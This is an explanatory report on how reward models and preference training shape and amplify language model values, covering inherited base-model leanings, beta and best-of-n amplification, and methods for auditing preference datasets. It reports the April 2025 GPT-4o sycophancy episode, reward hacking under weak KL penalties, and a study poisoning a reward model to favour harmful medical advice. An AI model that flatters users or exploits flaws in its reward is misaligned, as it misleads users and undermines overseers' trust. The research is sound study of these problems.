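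On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first measurement, after 16,000 comparisons. It narrowed over the next few measurements, then stayed about the same for the rest of training, including the second pass through the data. During training, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "decision".

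| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap in agency and communion at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remains, but tends to shrink with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely closed |
| Qwen and either of the others | Up to 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, with a different training method | Over 630,000 | Remains large |

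The threshold of about 100,000 pairs is only a rough guide. It seems to rest on one training run per setting, and the researchers tracked the gap using only the question about the greatest thing ever. Still, many open projects fall below it. For example, the popular version of UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt has at most about 64,000 pairs.

There were also two exceptions. Reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones. On the Skywork data, this gap didn't narrow and may have widened.

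The other exception is a pair of "generalizable reward models", or GRMs, from a different team. The GRM method keeps the base model's last layer alongside the new one and penalises training that damages the model's ability to write text. This could easily preserve the base model's leanings too, although nobody has tested the penalty separately. Both models in the 2025 "love" and "freedom" example are GRMs, so the most vivid illustration of inherited values probably exaggerates how much reward models usually inherit.

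The type of data may matter more than the amount. Puri and Prakash started with a Llama-based reward model that its developer had trained on 26 million pairs, then trained it on 1,000 more that marked harmful medical advice as preferred. The harmful answer then scored higher in 87.6% of 799 test pairs covering eight kinds of advice, up from 0%. When the 1,000 pairs instead marked the more polite of two sound answers as preferred, the share rose to only 9.5%.

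This fits the earlier point that a pair gives no information about a value on which its answers don't differ. General preference data probably contains few clear choices between agency and communion, so even 77,000 pairs may give little information about that preference, whereas all 1,000 medical pairs differed in harmfulness. A deployer that wants to correct an inherited leaning would therefore probably do better with a small set of pairs that differ on the relevant value, labelled by its target group, than with a much larger general dataset. It may need more than 1,000 pairs, however, because subtler values may be harder to change. The original reward model already separated sound from harmful advice very clearly, which probably made that preference easy to reverse.

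### From one-word answers to full ones

Deployers rarely want one-word answers, so how much these findings matter in practice depends on whether they carry over to longer ones. Christian and colleagues have some evidence that they do from a 2025 paper, in which they adapted an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. The algorithm starts from a filler string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the string's score. The best long answers it found were about love or about how subjective the question is, and the worst were strings of code, much like the one-word results. But they reported this search for only one reward model, the small Gemma-based GRM, so it can't show that Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ on long answers. Many of the strings were also ungrammatical, and a trained policy would be unlikely to write them.

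Evidence from trained policies is also limited. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tuned Qwen and Llama models on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At intervals during training, they gave the models situations such as a friend asking about a cake that the speaker would rate at one star out of five. The model picked one of eight replies, for example "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula from research on human politeness, which treats the value of a reply as a weighted sum of three goals:

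$$U=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}.$$

The speaker aims to inform the listener, make them feel good, and come across as someone who strikes a particular balance between the two.

The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback raised the weight on informing, and training on HH-RLHF raised the weight on kindness, but the Qwen models kept a higher weight on informing than the Llama models with either dataset and either algorithm. This resembles the pattern in the reward models, though the cause is partly different. Every PPO run used ArmoRM as its reward model, so the differences between Qwen and Llama in those runs came from the policies' starting points. The penalty for moving away from the reference model helps preserve those differences. The replies were only a word or two long.

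The gap between reward models could be smaller on full answers than on single words. Preference datasets consist mostly of full answers, so the labels constrain those scores more directly and leave less to the base model. However, the same network scores both, and some of what it learns transfers between lengths. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models that output only a number can stay accurate on answers longer than those they trained on, but values may not transfer in the same way as accuracy.

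A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write two good answers of equal length to each of many everyday prompts, one stressing agency and the other communion. For the panic prompt, the agency answer might remind the user of their ability and preparation, and the communion answer might suggest rehearsing with a friend. Reward models trained on the same data but built on different base models would score both answers. Researchers would then train a policy on each reward model's scores and compare what the policies write. Neither paper by Christian and colleagues includes such an experiment, so the size of the inherited difference in ordinary answers is still unknown.

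## How training enlarges small differences in score

A scoring function can pick up a bias from the annotators, an AI judge or the base model. How much users notice the bias depends partly on how strongly training optimises the model for high scores. With enough optimisation, the model almost always gives the answer that the labels only slightly favoured.

### From a 60–40 split to near-uniform answers

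Suppose annotators preferred the warm answer to the panic prompt by 60% to 40%. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the warm answer higher by $\ln(1.5)\approx 0.405$. By the formula for the optimal policy, training then multiplies the reference model's odds of a warm answer by

$$e^{0.405/\beta}=1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ the multiplier is 1.5. With $\beta=0.1$ it is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The table shows how often the tuned model answers warmly.

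| $\beta$ | Reference model warm 50% of the time | Reference model warm 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 45.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 86.5% |

The tuned model matches the annotators only when $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model starts with no preference. For the blunter reference model, a $\beta$ of about 0.16 would also happen to give 60%, but it would give the wrong share on any prompt where the reference model started from different odds.

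*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80–20 split among annotators becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. At 0.01, even a 51–49 split becomes 98% to 2%.

Training runs usually stop short of these optimal values, and a reward model may make the score difference too large or too small. A small $\beta$ is therefore a warning sign of large amplification, but it doesn't determine the amount by itself.

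Amplification can also be useful. If 60% of annotators pick the correct date for a historical event and 40% pick a wrong one, a model that gives the correct date 98% of the time is better than one that copies the annotators. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about HH-RLHF, where much of the disagreement may be random error. Training then works like a majority vote, which removes noise but also removes sincere minority views.

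### Best-of-n as another form of pressure

A deployer can create the same effect without training anything. In best-of-n, it samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scoring function prefers warm answers and the model writes one with probability $q$, the user sees a blunt answer only when all $n$ samples are blunt. The chance of a warm answer is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a model is warm half the time, six samples raise the share of warm responses to 98%, about the same as training with $\beta=0.1$ in the example. If it is warm 10% of the time, it takes 19 samples to reach 86%.

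Unlike training with a penalty, best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. It selects the warm answer whether 51% or 99% of annotators preferred it, so it can enlarge even a slight preference.

It is also limited to what the model writes. If earlier training has left a rented model giving blunt answers only 1.7% of the time, a deployer needs about 40 samples for an even chance of seeing one. Slocum and colleagues found a related drawback in mathematics. On the hardest problems in a grade-school collection, with 128 attempts at each, a model they had trained to keep its answers varied did 10% better than one trained with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely method usually works.

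### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model almost ignores minority preferences. They show that this can happen even with a perfect reward model. If the reference model almost never gives an answer, multiplying the answer's probability may not make it appear, however many annotators liked it. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model doesn't solve this.

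In experiments with two small models, the researchers sampled pairs of answers and found that the reference model often gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. However, they compared the probabilities of exact texts, and they acknowledge that a longer text is usually far less probable than a shorter one because it contains more words. The lopsided probabilities therefore don't show that the model would express only one of two opinions.

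Researchers also disagree about what causes the collapse. Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty, as do Slocum and colleagues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves diversity in planning tasks if the base model is reasonably capable.

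Much of this disagreement comes from different points of comparison. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, even after a 51–49 vote. The penalty preserves more variety, but it pulls the policy towards the reference model's distribution of answers rather than the split among annotators.

Xiao and colleagues' correction replaces the penalty with a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's answers are:

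$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

The solution no longer depends on the reference model, so a 60–40 split in the labels gives a 60–40 split in the answers. But the reference model had also kept the text readable. With this correction, the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose from about 7 to 2,344. One output from the larger model, Llama-2-7B, just repeated the word "thank".

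The researchers therefore limited the entropy reward to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the policy's and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for the smaller model. But the closer match didn't clearly produce more variety. Llama's measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which the researchers interpret as less varied output, and its answers more than doubled in length.

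Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into its two parts. One part rewards entropy, with weight $\alpha$, and the other discourages text that the reference model finds unlikely, with weight $\beta$. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, a model trained on the 60–40 labels gives warm answers 60% of the time if the reference model was evenly split, and 55% if the reference model gave them 10% of the time.

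In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than the usual approach of making word choice more random. Quality still fell as $\alpha$ rose, and the best settings lay between ordinary DPO and proportional answers. A deployer can use such a method to preserve more minority views, but shouldn't expect exact proportions.

### Over-optimisation

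So far the scores have been accurate. Real scores contain errors, and pressure enlarges those too. If a score is the sum of the target group's true preference $u$ and an error $\varepsilon$, the optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability by

$$e^{(u+\varepsilon)/\beta}=e^{u/\beta}\,e^{\varepsilon/\beta}.$$

Training therefore rewards a mistake in an answer's favour exactly as strongly as real merit.

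Suppose the reference model gives the panicking user a flattering answer once in 1,000 times. The target group likes it no better than the usual answers, but the reward model scores it 1 point too high. With $\beta=1$, the tuned model gives this answer about 0.3% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the tuned model gives it 96% of the time. A test of the reward model on 1,000 ordinary answers would probably include only one or two flattering ones, so the flaw would barely affect its measured accuracy.

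Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving or started to fall. Partly to prevent this, developers penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that a small penalty weight $\beta$ makes training prone to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the score.

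Best-of-n has a weaker effect in this example. With 16 samples, the flattering answer would reach the user about 1.6% of the time, because the model still rarely writes it. A deployer should therefore test a scoring function with as much optimization as it plans to use, since a score that works for choosing among a few samples may fail as a training target.

### Dialects, languages and countries

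An early attempt to measure such effects on finished models gave mixed results. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine open 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at different stages of training.

In the dialect test, each model had to guess the secret word from transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. The base models did about equally badly with all three groups, at 5% to 8% correct. Training helped with every dialect, but most with American English, and the gap grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers. Preference training had a much smaller effect, so the dialect gap is poor evidence of amplified preferences.

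Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and did not get significantly worse in any. On a second test, finding an answer in a passage, two of the four finished chat models improved in most languages, while Zephyr got worse in six of nine. The fine-tuning data probably explains the difference. About 13% of Tülu's data was in languages other than English, largely by accident, whereas Zephyr's was 99.9% English.

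The models' answers moved towards American opinion, relative to opinion in some other countries. The researchers used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion. The chat version's answers were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Its lean towards the US over Jordan grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points. The change relative to Germany or Australia was not significant.

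Ryan and colleagues used the reward model that had trained the Starling chat model to score 181 countries as answers to questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. On average, it ranked the US above 99.4% of the other countries, and its rankings closely matched Americans' views in opinion polls. But the finished Starling model's rankings hardly resembled the reward model's and stayed close to those of its base model, Mistral.

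The researchers think this is because questions about countries rarely came up in preference training, so the policy was seldom scored on them. They didn't test this directly, but it suggests a limit on the earlier calculations, which apply only to prompts that training covers. Christian and colleagues expect a tuned model to reflect the words its reward model scores highest, such as "love" or "freedom", but this may depend on how often the training prompts elicit such words.

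### Whether models express a narrower range of opinions

More recent studies compare base models with post-trained versions, which have been through fine-tuning, preference training and sometimes other reinforcement learning. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three pairs of open models answer 59 economic questions from a US survey by the Pew Research Center. The models played survey participants, sometimes with a given political or religious identity, and answered in their own words. An AI judge then matched each reply to one of four options.

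| Model | Answers that would have to change to match the public: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 26% | 46% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 25% | 37% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 27% | 43% |

Spreading the answers evenly over the options would have given 27%. The post-trained models did worse than that, and the base models did little better. The base models did have a clear advantage on a second measure, which penalises near misses less. The post-trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times more alike in their wording, even with extra randomness. When given identities, the post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

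Post-training hadn't erased the models' information about public opinion. When the researchers prompted the models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option, the post-trained version was more accurate in two of the three pairs. This fits an argument, reported by Lambert, that reinforcement learning can shift a model towards high-scoring answers while leaving its earlier knowledge intact. A deployer may therefore get a better picture of public opinion by prompting a tuned model to estimate it than by sampling the model's answers. However, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) followed one open model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training stages and found that, without a statistical correction, its estimates became less accurate on two of three survey collections.

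The narrowing may involve more than amplified majorities. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the choices of about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. If training had only made the most common choice more likely, the models would have picked that choice as often as before and their accuracy would not have fallen, but it also fell.

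The average effect was small, with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models. It grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The effect doesn't seem inevitable, because fine-tuning on human choices made another model, Centaur, better at predicting people in new experiments. But Binz and colleagues studied behaviour in experiments rather than opinions, so their results are only indirect evidence about the range of views a model expresses.

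Grief-Albert and colleagues say the stage at which diversity disappears is unknown, and neither their study nor Binz and colleagues' isolates preference training. The OLMo study tested the model before and after DPO, but it measured the accuracy of the model's estimates, not the variety of its answers. Slocum and colleagues' experiment is more direct. They changed the weight on entropy while using the same preference data, and answers were generally more varied when the weight was higher. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also cites a 2023 finding that models trained with the usual KL penalty can express a limited range of political views. The evidence is fairly strong that post-trained open models give less varied answers, and the training objective is probably one cause. How much it contributes in the largest commercial models is unclear, partly because their developers don't release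 the base versions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a deployed product involved sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company believed went wrong.

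OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, with different weights. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes, including some involving memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or a test of each change on its own.

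An example shows how a new signal could have such a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a frank one, and user feedback scores it 0.5 higher. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, training on the main signal alone leaves 5% flattering answers. An equal mix of the two signals scores the flattering answer only 0.1 higher, but training on that mix raises the share of flattering answers to 73%.

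OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well.

That trial was a weak check on this change because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If people tend to reward flattery in the moment, the training signal and the test have the same error, and a more flattering model does well on both. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a thread on the company's community forum).

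On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials had good results. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates before release. OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as often useful.

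## Reading the values in a preference dataset

OpenAI learned what its thumbs-up data rewarded only after it had released the updated GPT-4o. A developer can often find out sooner, because the labels already contain the pattern that training will pick up. The main obstacle is the size of the dataset, since few organisations could read hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

### Features that separate two answers

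Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, begin with the answers and ignore the labels. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Subtracting one list from the other captures how two answers differ, but nobody can read the result. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each difference as a sum of a few recurring ones:

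$$e(y_1)-e(y_2)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\,d_j.$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, and each $d_j$ is a feature that the network learns from the dataset. The number $z_j$ is positive if the first answer has more of that feature and negative if the second does. On average, about four of the 32 features are active in each pair.

GPT-5 then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes the feature in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature if the smaller model's judgments correlate significantly with $z_j$. In a typical dataset, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

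These features show a dataset's measurable preferences, meaning the differences on which annotators had a chance to express a view. A developer can inspect them before paying for any labels. For example, people were asked to start conversations about values in both PRISM and Community Alignment, but the models' answers in PRISM differ mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question, while those in Community Alignment differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Labels carry no information about a value on which the answers never differ. However, the answers may still differ on a value that is missing from the 32 features, because the network may miss a rare difference.

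Expressed preferences are the features that predict which answer won. For each feature separately, the researchers fit

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(a+b_j z_j+c\,\ell\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ holds length constant, so a feature gets no credit merely for appearing in longer answers.

Each reported effect is the first answer's predicted win rate when it has the feature, minus its predicted win rate when the second answer has the feature. The order of the answers is random, so if the answer with the feature wins a fraction $p$ of the time, the reported effect is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. An effect of −31 points means that the answer with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time, not the 19% you would get by subtracting 31 from 50.

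### What the labels reward

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers and all non-English text. The language filter removes most of the Community Alignment dataset. The table gives some of the effects, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
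| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
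| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | Fulfils a request that breaks content guidelines | +10 | 15% |

In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer had usually declined a toxic request and the other had complied, and voters nearly always chose the one that complied. HH-RLHF's annotators had a slight preference in the other direction. By the conversion above, an answer that engaged with a violent or illegal request won about 43% of the time.

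Community Alignment's annotators may have tended to reject answers that raised sustainability because the topic was often irrelevant to the request. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, a beginner asked for help building a website. The losing answer opened with the environmental impact of having a website, and the winning one explained how to start. The instruction to make the candidate answers diverse may have introduced sustainability into many conversations like this. A reward model trained on the labels could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when users ask about it.

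### How far to trust the features

Movva and colleagues tested how much of the labels' information the features capture by using the features to predict choices. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random pair that the first answer won above a random pair that it lost. Chance is 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 over five datasets, while a reward model trained on the same labels averaged 0.766.

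On average, the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance, but this share ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. A list of features for HH-RLHF therefore omits most of what a model could learn from its labels. This may be partly because the features don't depend on the prompt. When the researchers let the embeddings interact with the prompt, the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

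Some of Community Alignment's annotators had explained their choices in writing, so the features could also be checked against those explanations. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The language model that judged the matches ignored direction, so an annotator who praised a list counted as matching a feature about avoiding lists. The test therefore provides some evidence that the features capture topics that mattered to annotators, but little evidence that the estimated effects have the right sign.

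The descriptions are less reliable than the features. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of only about 0.18, which would account for about 3% of the variation in its feature. The average correlation was 0.33. Even the description of the refusal feature on LMArena may be too narrow. The feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so nearly half of the active pairs probably contain something milder, such as an evasive answer. Movva and colleagues advise reading examples across a feature's whole range before relying on its description.

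These checks don't show that a model trained on the data will change as the features suggest. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested this with Dolci, an open preference dataset, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal activity, grouped related features, and predicted which groups would become more common in its answers. Then they trained the model with DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in what changed for features measured across the whole dataset, but 58% for features tied to one kind of prompt, probably because many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

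The analysis also found examples in Dolci that reward complying with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on safety tests than before DPO. Looking at prompts separately matters here because more refusals would be desirable for dangerous requests but undesirable for harmless ones, and an average over the dataset combines the two.

### Relabelling pairs and separating annotators

A developer can also use a feature to find the pairs where it appears and change their labels. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels, starting with the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a small reward model on the edited dataset. The model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on the other questions, such as mathematics and instruction-following, didn't change significantly.

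That is a large gain from a small edit, but the reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The edit also replaces the voters' preference with the researchers'. Some of the reversed pairs involve crude or sexual fiction, and a deployer whose product is for adults might agree with the voters on those. Reversing the same number of labels also changes LMArena's ranking of models. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

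Removing pairs that show a behaviour doesn't always stop the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out Dolci's examples of questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They suspect related examples elsewhere in the data had the same effect, since the earlier fine-tuning data contained many more of them.

An average effect can also conceal opposite tastes. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues let the effect of a feature vary between annotators. For annotator $k$,

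$$b_{j,k}\sim\mathcal{N}(b_j,\tau_j^2),$$

where $\tau_j$ measures how much people differ. The most divisive feature by far was prose instead of lists, with an average of −0.37 and a spread of 0.42. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, despite its poor average. For sustainability the figures are −0.28 and 0.22, which by the same calculation would leave about 10% of annotators in favour.

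They then gave each frequent annotator a personal weight on the prose feature alone, learned from up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but the developer knows exactly what it has personalised, and can adapt formatting to each user without personalising political content.

### Turning choices into written principles

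Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the labels to a short list of principles, or constitution, that would let a language model reproduce them. If $p$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, the aim is

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{with at most } n \text{ principles in } c.$$

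A language model first sees individual pairs with their labels and proposes principles that might explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar proposals and keep one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The principles with the most correct votes, after subtracting incorrect ones, form the constitution.

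By default, the method drops any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. This keeps the list general but could leave out rare, important preferences. For example, it might drop a principle about violent or illegal requests in HH-RLHF, since Movva and colleagues' corresponding feature appears in only 9% of pairs.

In the most convincing test, Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a set of human choices, so that the language model would not naturally agree with them, and derived principles from 65 pairs. With those principles, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without them. The principles did not improve agreement with the original labels, because GPT-4o already matched most of those labels. High agreement on ordinary data can therefore come from the model's own preferences, and is weak evidence that the principles explain the human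 choices.

Findeis and colleagues also tried to explain why PRISM participants from one region had ranked a Mistral model unusually high. The principles suggested that these participants liked concise answers. But the researchers used only 30 pairs, and the Mistral model had won all of them, so any habit of that model would have looked like a preference of the group.

A list of principles also doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a language model the whole list with taking a majority vote of the separate principles. The two methods picked the same answer 73% of the time, and filtering and rewriting the principles raised this to 78%. Different language models agreed on which answer a single principle favoured 73% of the time, while one model agreed with itself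 81% of the time. Anyone who publishes a constitution should therefore name the model that applied it and explain how the principles were combined.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the ten strongest features or principles from each on five datasets. Their own method produced 43 features out of 50 that significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 principles out of 50 from the other method. The principles for LMArena missed the dislike of refusals and the preference for formatting. However, many principles remained significant when they tested both sets together, so each method found something that the other missed.

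A developer that already knows which traits it cares about can skip the discovery step. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, test a fixed list of traits and report each trait's "strength", which is agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs where the trait applies. For refusals in arena data, the strength is −0.05, which is consistent with Movva and colleagues' −31 points because −0.31 multiplied by 16% is also −0.05. Strength shows how much a trait matters across the whole dataset, so a deployer worried about rare requests needs the agreement figure for only the pairs where the trait applies.

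### Sorting text by the values it concerns

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) took seven categories of values from the academic literature on ethics and human values instead of deriving them from the data. The categories include "information seeking", "wisdom and knowledge" and "justice and human/animal rights". Five researchers labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF after reaching high agreement on a trial set (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85). The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three full datasets. People checked 500 of its decisions and found 84% correct.

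The two information categories dominated in every dataset. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of HH-RLHF and 0.04% of WebGPT Comparisons, an OpenAI dataset, or about eight of its 19,578 texts.

These shares don't show what annotators preferred. In HH-RLHF, wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. Similar figures are expected because the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair share the whole conversation up to the last answer. The classifier read at most 128 tokens of each text, so it may often have read the same words in both. The categories also depend heavily on the user's question. For example, a request for the nearest flu vaccination counts as information seeking.

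Value Imprint is therefore better suited to checking which values a dataset covers. A reward model can't learn much about justice from eight texts, however they are labeled. A deployer that advises tenants or refugees would have reason to collect more data before studying anyone's preferences.

### Reasons that the labels don't record

All three methods describe patterns in text, but those patterns may not be why people chose one answer over another. If answers that stress sustainability also tend to be off topic, the regression's estimate for sustainability includes the effect of both. The developer could separate the two effects by writing pairs in which both answers are equally relevant and only one mentions sustainability.

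A language model can suggest reasons for people's choices, but they may not be the real ones. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o explain 18,319 Chatbot Arena choices and grouped its explanations into 21 categories, led by clarity, thoroughness and accuracy. In a check with 50 people, raters selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time. But they were judging choices that other people had made, so the test shows only that the explanations are plausible. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that instead learns principles from reasons the annotators wrote themselves. This reduces the guesswork, though people don't always know why they preferred something.

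Some choices have no reason behind them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators rate greetings and routine factual answers because the task requires it, and that forced choices hide uncertainty. It recommends giving annotators an "unsure" option.

Other preferences may be real but hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predict human judgements from written criteria with models that also learn from the text directly. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The judgements were votes, prizes and editorial decisions, not ratings of chatbots, but the results suggest that a list of principles will miss more of what people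 value in a short story than in a legal answer.

### Mixing datasets with opposed preferences

Developers often combine several preference datasets to get more data. To see whether the datasets' preferences conflict, Movva and colleagues had one language model apply the same descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several traits helped an answer in some datasets and hurt it in others. For example, flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena but hurt in HH-RLHF, and a critical stance helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. The training mixture behind ArmoRM's backbone contains both HH-RLHF and Reddit votes.

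Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of pairs from LMArena and HH-RLHF. Treat the refusal features in the two datasets as the same choice, which is a simplification. A refusal then wins 34.5% of the time in LMArena and 57% in HH-RLHF. Since 16% of LMArena's pairs involve this choice and only 9% of HH-RLHF's do, the share of wins for refusals in the mixture is

$$\frac{16\times 34.5\%+9\times 57\%}{16+9}\approx 42.6\%.$$

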